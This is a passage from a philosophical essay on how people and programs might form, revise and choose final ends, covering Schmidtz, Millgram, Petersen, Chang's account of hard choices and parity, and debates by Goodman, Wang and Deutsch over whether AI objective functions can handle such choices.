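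Garver describes a case that fits less easily. Someone wants at first to be a doctor, but the more she sees of medicine, the more law school appeals to her. Practising law is not a way of being a doctor, so she seems to have replaced her end. A critic could say that she was specifying a vaguer end all along, such as having a worthwhile profession. If she had given up professions and joined a monastery, the critic could say that she had always wanted a good life. But an end that vague fits almost anything she might do, much like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does. The critic can truthfully say that her final end never changed, but we learn almost nothing about her from that.

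### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

Schmidtz has his own account of how a person could rationally choose a final end. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something. In particular, she wants to settle on a career. She concludes that surgery would give her the career she wants, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery as an end in itself. Settling on a career was a maieutic end, Schmidtz's term for an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. (He takes the word from Socrates' "maieutic" method of teaching, in which the teacher acts as a midwife to ideas that the student already has.)

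If Schmidtz is right, the fourth step of the regress argument is false. Kate had a standard when she chose surgery, because it had to give her a career. But Schmidtz distinguishes her reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it. He himself, for example, may have cultivated a love of writing partly to help him get a university post. If he wrote only for the sake of his career, he would have no reason to write after retiring, but he thinks he could still want to.

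Schmidtz considers the objection that Kate still wants a career, so surgery still serves its original end. He answers that a person can value something without pursuing it. He values his car while it is parked on a hill, but he needs to act only if the brake fails. Similarly, Kate still values having a career, but she no longer pursues one because she already has it. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. She does not lose her reason when she achieves the end of settling on a career.

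The end of finding something to live for is harder to dispose of. According to Schmidtz, this end lies behind the search for a career, a spouse or an ideal, and Kate may never finish with it, since she could usually have more to live for. He responds to this difficulty by imagining that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to her husband only as a means of having someone to live for, she should drop her devotion and look for somebody else. She can't, because she came to live for him in particular.

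This is good evidence that her husband's welfare was a final end. It does not show whether Kate can also judge the end of finding something to live for, and in the simplest of his three models Schmidtz takes that end as given. In the second model he justifies it by survival, since people with something to live for have a stronger will to survive. In the third he justifies survival too. Kate needs to survive in order to practise surgery. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career, and she settled on a career in order to find something to live for, which helps her survive. Schmidtz says this circle is not vicious because its links have empirical content. He compares the bare instinct to survive to a launching pad that a rocket leaves behind.

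But a circle of ends can justify very little even when each end really does serve the next. A gambler may gamble to win money and want money only so that he can gamble. Gambling sometimes brings him money, and money lets him gamble, but neither fact gives him a reason to prefer this life to another. Schmidtz could answer that the gambler has less to live for than he might have had. He makes a similar criticism of a man who wants only to be high on drugs, and more cautiously of a chess grandmaster whose devotion to chess is stunting his capacity to care about anything else. The criticism seems fair, but it requires Schmidtz to compare whole lives by how much each gives a person to live for. He has found a reason for every end in Kate's circle, but he still uses one of those ends, having something to live for, to compare her circle with the gambler's.

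The measure is also rough. Kate can ask whether a pursuit would use her talents, be demanding enough, and feel important. Importance alone does not settle the matter, because someone overwhelmed by the problem of world hunger may have more to live for as the coach of a children's football team. Schmidtz compares these considerations to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which defines success without giving a procedure for achieving it. If the considerations don't single out one career, Kate can reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it.

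He concludes that there is no general algorithm for rationally choosing final ends. He says the same about choosing means, at least for beings like us, and gives the example of a man who cannot find a best car to buy. He does not try to prove that no program could do what Kate does.

### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

Kate had to guess as a teenager how surgery would suit her. Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* that people can learn what is worth pursuing much as they learn other things, by generalising from experience. Pleasant and unpleasant experiences serve as the observations. Buckareff's review of the book, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of a person who has drunk many pints of Guinness and found each worth drinking. The drinker concludes that Guinness in general is worth drinking, and this judgement guides what he orders in future.

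Buckareff points out that an instrumentalist would describe the drinker differently. The drinker predicts from his past pints that he will enjoy the next one, and he wants a beer that he will enjoy. Together, the prediction and the desire give him a reason to go to the pub, without any special kind of practical induction. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had proposed that we should not classify reasoning as practical when theoretical reasoning alone could reach the same conclusion. On this description, the drinker has learned a fact about Guinness and his final end has not changed, as the regress argument would lead us to expect.

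Millgram accepts this description for some cases. But it works only if the agent already has a desire that matches what she learns from experience, and he argues that in unfamiliar situations people have no such desire. Suppose the student goes to the boatyard with no interest in wood. After a few weeks she notices that a badly fitted plank annoys her even where paint will hide it, and that a well-fitted one pleases her. She concludes that good joints are worth making. She had no earlier desire that this discovery about joints could serve. She also could not have just decided to care about them, because Millgram argues that people cannot desire things at will.

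An instrumentalist may answer that the student did have a matching desire, a very general one for pleasant experiences. Buckareff is not certain that Millgram has dealt with the attempt to reduce practical induction to prediction, and Millgram's reply looks weak here. If the student makes good joints only because they please her, she has found a new means to pleasure. For practical induction to teach her a final end, her pleasure must be evidence that good joints matter, not what she wants from them.

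Friendship sometimes seems to work like this. A woman learns from many enjoyable evenings that a friend is worth having. Years later she sits with him through a long illness, though she does not enjoy it or expect to. She came to care about him because she enjoyed his company, but she does not stay with him for pleasure. An instrumentalist could say that she stays to avoid guilt, but she would feel guilty about leaving only if she already cared about him.

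The woman did have a standard, since she treated enjoyment as a sign that something was worth having. But a rule for forming ends need not itself be an end, just as someone can form beliefs by trusting her eyes without making that her aim. So practical induction offers another way to reject the fourth step of the regress argument. The rule may still be unreliable, since heroin is also pleasant, and she will need other experiences and other people's testimony to correct the judgments she bases on pleasure.

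Millgram gives another argument that people are entitled to use practical induction. Anyone who asks what to do assumes that there is a single agent who could act on the answer. According to Millgram, a person can be a single agent only if she can reconcile her conflicting concerns, and only practical induction supplies the judgements she needs to do so. If he is right, nobody can deliberate without relying on practical induction. Someone who relies on it could still adopt ends that are not worth having.

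### Is coherence the real final end?

Someone who specifies her ends so that they fit together seems to be guided by coherence. Petersen infers that maximal coherence is the true and fixed final goal of any agent that revises its ends in this way. He calls this goal the "umpire", a word he takes from Richardson, who asked whether people could deliberate without one. If Petersen is right, the regress of ends stops at an end that the agent cannot revise.

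Petersen gives the example of a person who wants some grapes and believes that they are out of reach. She may keep the desire and devise new ways to get them, or keep the belief and let the desire fade. Petersen thinks the outcome depends on what else she wants and believes, and on which change causes the fewest conflicts elsewhere. He compares this with planning the tables at a wedding, where the host scores how well each pair of guests would get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Programs can compute coherence in roughly this way. If people revise their ends like that, with scores that stay the same throughout, they are maximising an objective laid down in advance, and the no-fixed-objective reading would be false of them.

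However, coherence would be a strange thing to want for its own sake. The student could remove every conflict among her ends by giving up all but one, and if coherence were her only final end, she should be glad to do so. Petersen agrees that no agent could seek coherence alone; it must also satisfy demands it already has, such as the demand for food. His score could therefore count an abandoned end as a loss. But then the student's existing ends supply much of what the score measures, and coherence looks more like a way of combining them than a further end they all serve.

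Another difficulty is sour grapes, in which a person who cannot get something decides that she never really wanted it. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the person adjusts what she wants to suit what she believes. The change may make her ends more coherent, yet we would hesitate to say that she had learned something about the thing she gave up. Petersen can distinguish sour grapes from learning only if the person's other ends and beliefs count against the convenient change, and they may not if she has already made enough convenient changes.

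Richardson denies that any principle has final authority over deliberation. In a passage that Garver quotes, he says that deliberation need not end at any particular point, and that the "sovereign deliberator" decides when to end it. Petersen finds this dubious in light of naturalism and AI. If people are physical systems, some process in the student determines when she stops and what she has concluded by then. Anyone who wanted to build a machine that deliberates as she does would have to specify that process.

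He is right to ask, but the process need not maximise anything. The student might compare two specifications at a time, drop whichever bothers her more, and stop when she is tired. There may be no quantity that increases with every change she makes, yet a program could follow the same procedure. So the dispute depends partly on how people actually revise their ends. Petersen has found a fixed final end, or at least something that works like one, if one stable measure of fit guides every revision, but not if the student's idea of what counts as a conflict shifts while she deliberates. He writes that the nature of coherence reasoning needs further specification, by which he may mean only that philosophers have yet to describe it properly. But if the student also has to work out what coherence requires of her, she cannot do so by consulting a finished measure of coherence.

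Richardson's view has a drawback too. If no principle determines where deliberation should end, two people with the same ends might stop at different places without either having made a mistake. Garver remarks that people may not always welcome the sovereignty of the deliberator. He adds that some may think it safer to accept their ends without reasons, because an end that rests on reasons can later be challenged by better ones.

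### What the regress argument rules out

The regress argument does show that the student needs some standard for judging a change of ends. If she gives up medicine and has no standard of any kind by which this was an improvement, she cannot claim to have learned that medicine was the wrong end for her, only that she has changed. Richardson, Schmidtz and Millgram can all accept this, since each supplies a standard.

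It does not follow that one final standard lies behind all her revisions. Compare two claims:

- For every justified revision, there is some standard that justifies it.
- There is some standard that justifies every justified revision.

Each time we revise an end, we rely on something we are not then questioning. It doesn't follow that we rely on the same thing every time, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't imply that everyone has the same mother. The student might judge medicine by her need for something to live for, and later judge that need by what she has learned from her friends.

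Like Simon's argument about unsupported "shoulds", the regress argument applies to both people and computers. If it proved that no machine could learn a final end, it would also prove that the student couldn't learn one either.

The argument also doesn't show that unguided changes in ends never happen. It only excludes them from the definition of learning, and Schmidtz thinks they are common. People settle on some ends by habit, as when they come to love someone step by step, and other ends simply grip them. A student who comes to care about wooden hulls only because she has grown skilled at building them has acquired a final end without applying any standard. Schmidtz would still call her new end rational in a sense if acquiring it happened to give her something to live for, even though she neither chose nor pursued it for that purpose.

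## What if no ranking of the options is the correct one?

A student's standards for judging careers may not tell her which one to choose. Medicine might be more useful, while boatbuilding gives her more chance to work with her hands, and she may see nothing that settles how much each should count. On the no-correct-ranking reading, she doesn't necessarily need to think harder, because there may be no correct answer to find.

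The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such cases hard choices. She defines them in *Hard Choices* (2017) as choices in which each option is better in some relevant respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Even an unimportant choice, such as one between two desserts, can be hard in this sense.

### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa introduced the main argument for this view in 1974. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) illustrates it with a choice between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher. We fill in the details until neither career seems better, and then add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career is now better than it was, but it may still not be better than the philosophical one. If the two had been equal, any improvement to the legal career should have made it the better one.

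For the student, let M be the medical career on offer, B the boatbuilding career, and M+ the same medical career with a slightly larger grant for her studies. The argument then runs:

1. M is neither better nor worse than B.
2. M+ is better than M.
3. M+ is not better than B.
4. If M and B were equally good, anything better than M would also be better than B, so M+ would be better than B. Step 3 denies this, so M and B are not equally good.
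5. Therefore M is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Every step must use the same standard, such as how good each option is as a career for her. Otherwise a critic could say that the grant makes M+ better financially but not overall.

If the conclusion is true, no utility function can represent how the careers compare, because it would assign each career a number, and either one number is larger or the two are equal. The student would also violate the completeness axiom.

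### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Perhaps a correct ranking exists and the student doesn't know it. Medicine may be slightly better than boatbuilding, or slightly worse, and careers differ in so many ways that she could easily overlook a difference as small as the grant.

Chang answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so it's hard to see what fact she could be missing. (Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade while she drank the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang replied that the example could use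 two dresses hanging side by side.)

The student has no such authority over careers, and she could easily be wrong about which would suit her. Chang argues that people can still have good evidence that neither of two complicated options is better. She imagines an appointments committee that studies everything two philosophers have written, seeks opinions from around the world, and concludes after calm discussion that neither has shown more talent. Anyone who thinks the committee has missed a small difference, she argues, should explain why careful people make this mistake so often. An obvious explanation is that careful people regularly miss differences too small for their methods to detect, and may then report that there are none.

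Chang has another version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging particular careers. Chang compares a career in philosophy with a legal career at every possible salary, in steps of a dollar. Law is better if the salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. It seems absurd that a single dollar could turn the worse career into the better one, so at some salary law must be neither better nor worse. But if the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would still turn the worse career into the better one.

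This looks like the ancient puzzle in which adding one hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so a man with a million hairs is bald. The puzzle arises because "bald" is vague, and many philosophers, including John Broome, think "better" is vague in a similar way. On one version of their view, it is neither true nor false that medicine is better than boatbuilding. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang calls indeterminacy the least plausible explanation of hard cases. One reason she gives, in *Hard Choices*, is that people may settle an indeterminate matter arbitrarily, whereas hard choices seem to require more than that. This probably doesn't refute the view that "better" is vague. A judge deciding whether a borderline object counts as a weapon would not toss a coin, because somebody's liberty depends on the answer.

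When none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" applies, many philosophers conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks that a fourth relation, parity, may hold instead. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative either. Suppose also that a line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, who is very bad, and that each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. If a small change in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Chang denies that either this argument or the one about salaries depends on vagueness. But anyone who doubts the salary argument will probably doubt this one too, because both rely on many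 small steps that look harmless one at a time.

Chang explains parity as a difference between two options that has some size but doesn't make either one better. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, taste very different, but neither is tastier. The sorbet may be on a par with apple pie both with and without whipped cream, even though the pie is better with cream. So two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other, which is not true of equality.

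Each diagnosis gives the student a different account of her position. The last column follows what Chang says in her writings about how people may respond:

| Diagnosis | How medicine compares with boatbuilding | What the student may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she can't tell which | Select at random if she can't find out |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Settle the matter arbitrarily |
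| Incomparability | No comparison holds | Select at random, without the guidance of reason |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Commit to one, or drift into it |

The chooser has a complete ranking to discover only if the choice is hard because of her ignorance. Someone who argues that some choices have no correct ranking therefore needs to show that some hard choices are not cases of ignorance, but does not need to settle which of the other explanations is right.

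### When clear considerations give no order

So far the student has had no rule for combining her considerations. But even with a perfectly definite rule, she may not get a ranking. Suppose she adds a third option, making artificial limbs, and the only workshop with a vacancy is at the other end of the country. She can rank all three careers by each of the things she cares about:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
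|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Medicine | Limb-making | Boatbuilding |
| Handwork | Limb-making | Boatbuilding | Medicine |
| Nearness to her mother | Boatbuilding | Medicine | Limb-making |

Her rule is to prefer whichever of two careers does better on more of the three considerations. Medicine beats limb-making on usefulness and nearness, limb-making beats boatbuilding on usefulness and handwork, and boatbuilding beats medicine on handwork and nearness. Her preferences are therefore circular, like the company board's votes in Bales's example, although she has no doubt about any single consideration.

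She could instead give two points for each first place and one for each second, but then every career gets three points. To separate them, she would have to say how much more useful medicine is, or how much nearness matters. Howard Raiffa and his wife had to supply weights like these themselves. Under these rules, her rankings on each consideration do not determine an overall ranking of the three careers, though a correct one may still exist.

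Rizvi (2001), in *Preference Formation and the Axioms of Choice*, argues that such trouble is to be expected when people form preferences. The argument adapts a theorem about groups that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, known as the Paretian-liberal paradox. Sen considered rules that turn the preferences of individuals into a preference for society, and set three conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings the individuals have.
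- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- At least two people each have a pair of options that they alone decide between, such as whether to read a certain book themselves.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always avoid cycles. Rizvi treats how one person forms preferences as the same kind of problem, reinterprets the conditions to fit, and argues that they are reasonable there too.

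An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose the student has taken the job at the boatyard and cares about handwork and usefulness. She is considering three ways to spend her week:

- Hulls: she builds hulls on weekdays and carves wood on Saturdays.
- Crutches: she does the same, except that on Fridays she makes plain crutches for a hospital.
- Clinic: she builds hulls on weekdays, and on Saturdays she volunteers at a clinic and does no carving.

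Hulls is best for handwork, Crutches second and Clinic worst, since crutches are dull to make but the student at least makes them by hand. Crutches is best for usefulness, then Clinic, then Hulls. She lets her love of handwork decide what she makes at work, so she prefers Hulls to Crutches. She lets usefulness decide how she spends her Saturdays, so she prefers Clinic to Hulls. But Crutches is better than Clinic by both standards, so she also prefers Crutches to Clinic, and her preferences again form a cycle.

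Rizvi concludes that people are likely to have the rankings economists assume only in straightforward circumstances, so economists rely on them too much. The third condition is the doubtful one when we apply it to a single person. Society has a reason to let people decide what they read, because they have a right to do so. The student's love of handwork has no such right to decide what she does on Fridays, so she can stop letting it once she notices the cycle. Rizvi's argument is more convincing about people who keep parts of their lives separate than about someone who has thought about how those parts fit together. It also gives no reason to think computers are at a disadvantage, because a short program could follow the student's procedure and reach the same cycle.

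### Picking and committing

A student without a ranking still has to choose. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued in 1977 that when options are equally good, a rational person simply picks one. A shopper who wants one of two identical tins of soup takes either, and she would be foolish to look for a reason to prefer one. In *Hard Choices*, Chang accepts this for equal options, but she thinks people can do better than pick when careers are on a par.

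Chang distinguishes two kinds of reason. Given reasons come from facts that do not depend on a person's will, such as the fact that doctors relieve suffering. Will-based reasons come from a person's commitment. When the student's given reasons are on a par, she can commit herself to the usefulness of medicine, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. Its usefulness then becomes an additional reason for her to be a doctor, and she may have most reason to choose medicine. Someone else in the same position could commit to handwork and have most reason to build boats.

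She may also drift, which means choosing a career intentionally but without committing to anything about it, perhaps because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, and remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters". People make themselves into the particular agents they are by committing or drifting.

Chang argues that one fact can be two reasons if it has two sources. The usefulness of medicine was already a given reason for the student, and her commitment makes it a will-based reason as well. This is Chang's reply to the objection that commitment counts the same thing twice, since the student had already considered the usefulness of medicine when she found the careers on a par. Chang herself raises the same objection to Joseph Raz's proposal that a person who can't compare a pear with a banana may rationally choose the pear because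 she wants it. If her wanting it matters, Chang objects, she should have included it in the comparison from the beginning.

This works only if people can create reasons by willing them. Chang argues that commitment would make no sense otherwise, just as it would make no sense to stipulate what a word means if stipulating couldn't give it a meaning. She limits the power to cases where given reasons do not settle the matter, so nobody can will herself a reason to commit murder. But a person is free to withdraw a commitment a moment after making it, and a sceptic could say that a reason she can abolish at will hardly counts as a reason. Chang would presumably reply that love can end and is still a reason to stay with someone.

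### Do hard choices limit objective functions?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, infers from Chang's account that AI cannot resolve hard choices. In the main kinds of machine learning, a program learns by raising or lowering the value of an objective function, which reduces its results to a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so Goodman concludes that no such function can represent what matters in a hard choice.

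If options can be on a par, Goodman is right that no single number for each option can show it. But the number that guides a program's training need not measure the worth of the options. Suppose a program learns from examples labelled by people to sort pairs of careers into four classes: first better, second better, equal, and on a par. Its objective function counts its mistakes, so a single number guides its training even though no career is assigned a number.

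Wang (2025) accepts in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a program could in principle learn from such labels, but doubts that anyone could collect enough of them. Few people reliably distinguish options on a par from equal options, or from options they are unsure about, and their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. A traveller who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. This supports a narrower point that Goodman makes about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. If she has no complete ranking before she chooses, a program that assumes she has one will misinterpret her choice.

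A program can also use several objective functions at once. Wang suggests this, drawing on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Each juror stands for one permissible way of weighing the considerations. Wang's program would prefer an option only if all its objective functions agreed, and would otherwise report that the choice is hard.

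Suppose we score medicine 8 for usefulness and 3 for handwork, and boatbuilding 4 and 7. A surgical course with more practical training scores 8 and 3.5. If the student thinks it permissible to give usefulness anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the weight, two reward functions at the ends of that range are enough:

| | Usefulness 40%, handwork 60% | Usefulness 60%, handwork 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.0 | 6.0 |
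| Medicine with more practical training | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Boatbuilding | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The functions rank medicine and boatbuilding differently. Both rank the improved medical course above the original, but they still differ on whether it ranks above boatbuilding. The program has reproduced the pattern in the small-improvement argument. If the course scored 5 for handwork, both functions would rank it above boatbuilding, and the choice would no longer be hard.

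Listing every option that beats each alternative in at least one respect would not separate easy choices from hard ones. Wang points out that such a list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect. The set of reward functions can represent this choice as easy, because no permissible weighting favours the cake.

Wang has proposed this idea but not tested it. Somebody would also have to specify which weights are permissible, and the program would treat parity and incomparability alike, since it reports only that its functions disagree. Even so, the example blocks Goodman's general conclusion, because it shows that a program can lack a complete ranking even when each of its parts maximises a single number.

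Goodman's main illustration is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is meant to be fair to men and women. He cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about three plausible conditions of fairness. The first is that a score should mean the same in each group, so that 20 per cent of the people who score 20 per cent in either group are suitable. The other two are that suitable people should get the same average score in each group, and that unsuitable people should too. Suppose half the applicants in one group and a fifth in the other are suitable, and the algorithm knows nothing else about them. If it scores everyone in the first group 50 per cent and everyone in the second 20 per cent, the scores are accurate, but suitable people in the second group score lower than suitable people in the first. Giving everyone 35 per cent would remove that difference but make the scores inaccurate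 for both groups.

Goodman says that the rival conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one. But the theorem proves only that the conditions conflict, and one condition could still matter more than another. Honesty and tact, for example, can conflict even when honesty plainly matters more. To show parity, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement argument for definitions of fairness. He also claims that we should not leave this decision to machines, which doesn't depend on parity. We might want people to be accountable for the decision even if a program could make it well.

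### Could a program commit?

In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang is more hopeful than Goodman about what machines could recognise. She proposes that designers build machines to identify hard choices and bring in a person at that point, because she thinks nothing about the options ever makes it permissible to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin. This would suit slow decisions, such as how to distribute donated livers. In a study Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of distribution policies, discarded those that others clearly beat, and left the rest to policymakers. But a driverless car can't stop to ask its passengers how to balance their comfort against other people's safety. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, and points out that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without expecting it to find any choice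 hard.

If nobody is available to ask, a program could break the tie with a coin flip, record the result as "medicine", and give usefulness slightly more weight from then on. A year later, it would favour a hospital job over one in a joinery, applying its earlier decision to a new case as a committed person does. But it would favour usefulness only because of the coin flip, and it would never reconsider. A better program would examine the features of each option, choose one in a way that depended on its existing values, and reopen the question if the decision kept producing conflicts.

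A defender of Chang can say that even this program has only adopted a policy. *Hard Choices* denies that commitment is any combination of beliefs, desires, plans and policies. When the student commits to being useful, she wills an option's usefulness to be a reason for her to choose it, and can then take responsibility for the choice as her own. Wang adds that known AI systems revise their objectives only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes, and that this is quite unlike how people reconsider their own ends.

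The programmer's best answer is to ask why the student committed to usefulness rather than handwork. If her character and history led her to it, something in a program could play the same part. If nothing led her to it, it is hard to see how her commitment differed from a coin toss. Chang could reply that the causes don't matter, because the student's commitment creates a reason even if a scientist could have predicted it. But then being predictable from its code doesn't prevent a program from committing either. Chang would need a separate argument that programs cannot have wills, and the small-improvement argument doesn't provide one. Wang is right that nobody designed the student to serve a purpose, but a person whose parents planned her whole upbringing around a career in medicine could still commit to building boats.

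## Is inventing a new goal something no program could do?

Wang's program for hard choices compares options that somebody has typed in, such as medicine and boatbuilding. The biology student thought of a new option, making artificial limbs, which nobody had offered her as a career. Several writers believe that no mechanism could take this step. Their reasons differ a good deal, and the physicist David Deutsch, whose version is perhaps the best known, thinks that a computer could take it.

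### Chess engines and chess players

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch compares thinking with what a chess engine does. A chess position has a tree of possible continuations that is finite but far too big to search completely. The engine looks for a continuation that leads to checkmate or, failing that, to a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to reach that goal. A person can decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, to lose on purpose, or to invent a different game. An engine can't consider any of this, and Deutsch thinks it plays well because its designers left such ideas out.

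He accepts that a person's quest for understanding is also a search, through a space of ideas too large to explore in full. But nobody sets its objective beforehand, because "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, and people create and improve them as they search. If a fixed goal were used to score every idea, the scores would act as promised rewards and threatened punishments, which he considers the wrong way to look for a better goal. If the student had scored every afternoon by how much it helped her application to medical school, she would never have spent one in a joinery and might never have thought of making limbs.

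In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel objected that programs such as AlphaZero start from an almost blank network and seem to work out good moves for themselves. Deutsch replied that this is possible in chess, but that most value in the economy comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would like a smartphone. He said that only an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program capable of the same kinds of thinking as a person, could have that idea. AlphaZero is a weak counterexample when it comes to goals, because it learned how to win but did not choose winning as its goal.

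Patel's other example was a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another animal do so. Deutsch answered that animals inherit very sophisticated programs, which work in surroundings their ancestors never met. He said a wolf chasing a rabbit needs no creativity, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. This can't be the right test, because Deutsch is willing to assume that a thinking program is deterministic, and two copies of such a program would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. He presumably means that the wolf's knowledge was already in its genes, whereas a person creates hers. That claim is about where an idea came from, so we can't check it just by watching the animal.

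### A fixed program without a fixed objective

Deutsch says that all thinking is a form of computation. He argues that we can assume an AGI is deterministic without losing generality, since an AGI that used random numbers would still be an AGI if we replaced them with the output of a program that imitates randomness. He told Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that he is nothing but a program running in his brain. In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Naval (2024), he guessed that he could write an AGI on his own computer if he knew how. So he holds the no-fixed-objective reading and rejects the non-computability reading.

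A program with fixed instructions can still change its objective, because it can store the objective in memory, like any other data, and overwrite it. For example, a chess program might store the line "win". Its instructions are to choose moves that suit the line, and from time to time to compare the line with everything else in memory and rewrite it. After a year, the line may read "find positions that nobody has played", even though the instructions are the same. The difficulty is writing instructions that would rewrite the line well.

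Deutsch's account of prehistory confirms that this is what he means. He says our ancestors had brains capable of thought for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing. He thinks their societies trained children so relentlessly to conform that everyone grew up with the same aim, to avoid punishments and get rewards, which in effect reduced them to AIs. This history is speculative, and the long stagnation might have had other causes. But anyone who believes it must think the same kind of brain can work with or without a fixed objective, so computation cannot be what distinguishes the two ways of working.

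Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that, in a public conversation in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions.

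GPT-8 would be a program, so by accepting the test Deutsch allowed that a program might choose its own problem. Someone who held the non-computability reading would have to insist that GPT-8's story was false, however good it sounded. The story alone would be weak evidence, because a program trained on scientists' memoirs could describe a long fascination with gravity even if an engineer had typed in the problem that morning. We would want to see its records and find out what else it had considered and whether it kept working on gravity without being asked.

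### Deciding as the creation of options

Deutsch had criticised the usual picture of decision-making in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His chapter on choices begins with the problem of dividing the seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Kagach, in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, illustrates the problem with the example of a state that has 1 per cent of the population and is therefore entitled to 4.35 of the 435 seats. That number has to be rounded, and the schemes that keep every state within a seat of its entitlement are unfair in other ways. Deutsch then turns to a theorem of Kenneth Arrow, which is related to Sen's but older. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking of given alternatives. He proved that none can meet a short list of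 reasonable conditions.

Deutsch argues that the theorists misunderstand deciding because they treat it as selecting from existing options by a fixed formula. As a defender of his paraphrases the complaint in *The Credence Assumption*, this omits the most important element, the creation of new options. For example, Alice, Bob and Carol, the company board whose majority votes went round in a circle, cannot settle on plan X, Y or Z by voting. If Carol thinks of a plan W that all three prefer to the others, the circle no longer matters, and no way of counting votes would have produced W.

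Arrow's theorem is still true, and it applies to a board on which nobody thinks of W. The online essay *arrow impossibility* restates Deutsch's argument and adds that voters' preferences change while parties revise their manifestos, so the preferences are not fixed inputs either. It concludes that Arrow's conception of rational decision-making is irrational. That goes too far, because the essay also admits that people eventually have to select a candidate, and Arrow's theorem applies at that stage.

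The criticism is a fair description of the formal theory, and it applies to individuals too, as Raiffa's overlooked doctorate showed. Simon had made a similar complaint in 1953, and *The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) found that most research on decisions still used options the researchers had set in advance. How people generate options was not well understood. Practitioners have taken a broader view. Keeney (2021), who teaches business decision-making, includes identifying a complete set of objectives and creating good alternatives among the skills of a decision maker. His guidelines are for people, though, who still have to come up with the objectives and alternatives themselves.

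*The Credence Assumption* compares decisions with evolution. People make up ideas out of thin air, which is like mutation, and then criticise them, which is like selection. For example, if you announce that you have taken up drinking and driving as a hobby, your family will try to talk you out of it. As an argument against mechanism, this comparison would defeat itself, because computers can run variation and selection. But Deutsch thinks that human creativity does more than evolution does. In the interview with Naval, he says that evolution can only make small changes, each of which has to leave a living organism, whereas someone with an explanation can skip the intermediate steps. An engineer can propose a different kind of tailplane in one sentence, but reaching it by small mutations would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that don't fly. That is a good reason to expect little from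 a program that only mutates its goals at random, but not a reason to think that a program could never have explanations.

### Judgement and imagination

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum instead separated people from machines by distinguishing choosing from deciding. He held that deciding is calculation, so people can program it, but that choosing takes judgement. On this account, a computer could have decided between Harvard and Columbia once it had Raiffa's weights, but only the Raiffas could choose the weights.

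This sounds like the non-computability reading, but Weizenbaum's main conclusion was moral. He thought people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers could do them. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in some such cases, but objected that it would reach them on a basis no human being should accept. Unlike a program, a judge knows from her own life what it is to lose a year of it. That may be a sound reason to keep programs out of courtrooms, but it doesn't show that a program could never form a goal, only that its goals would come from a different kind of history.

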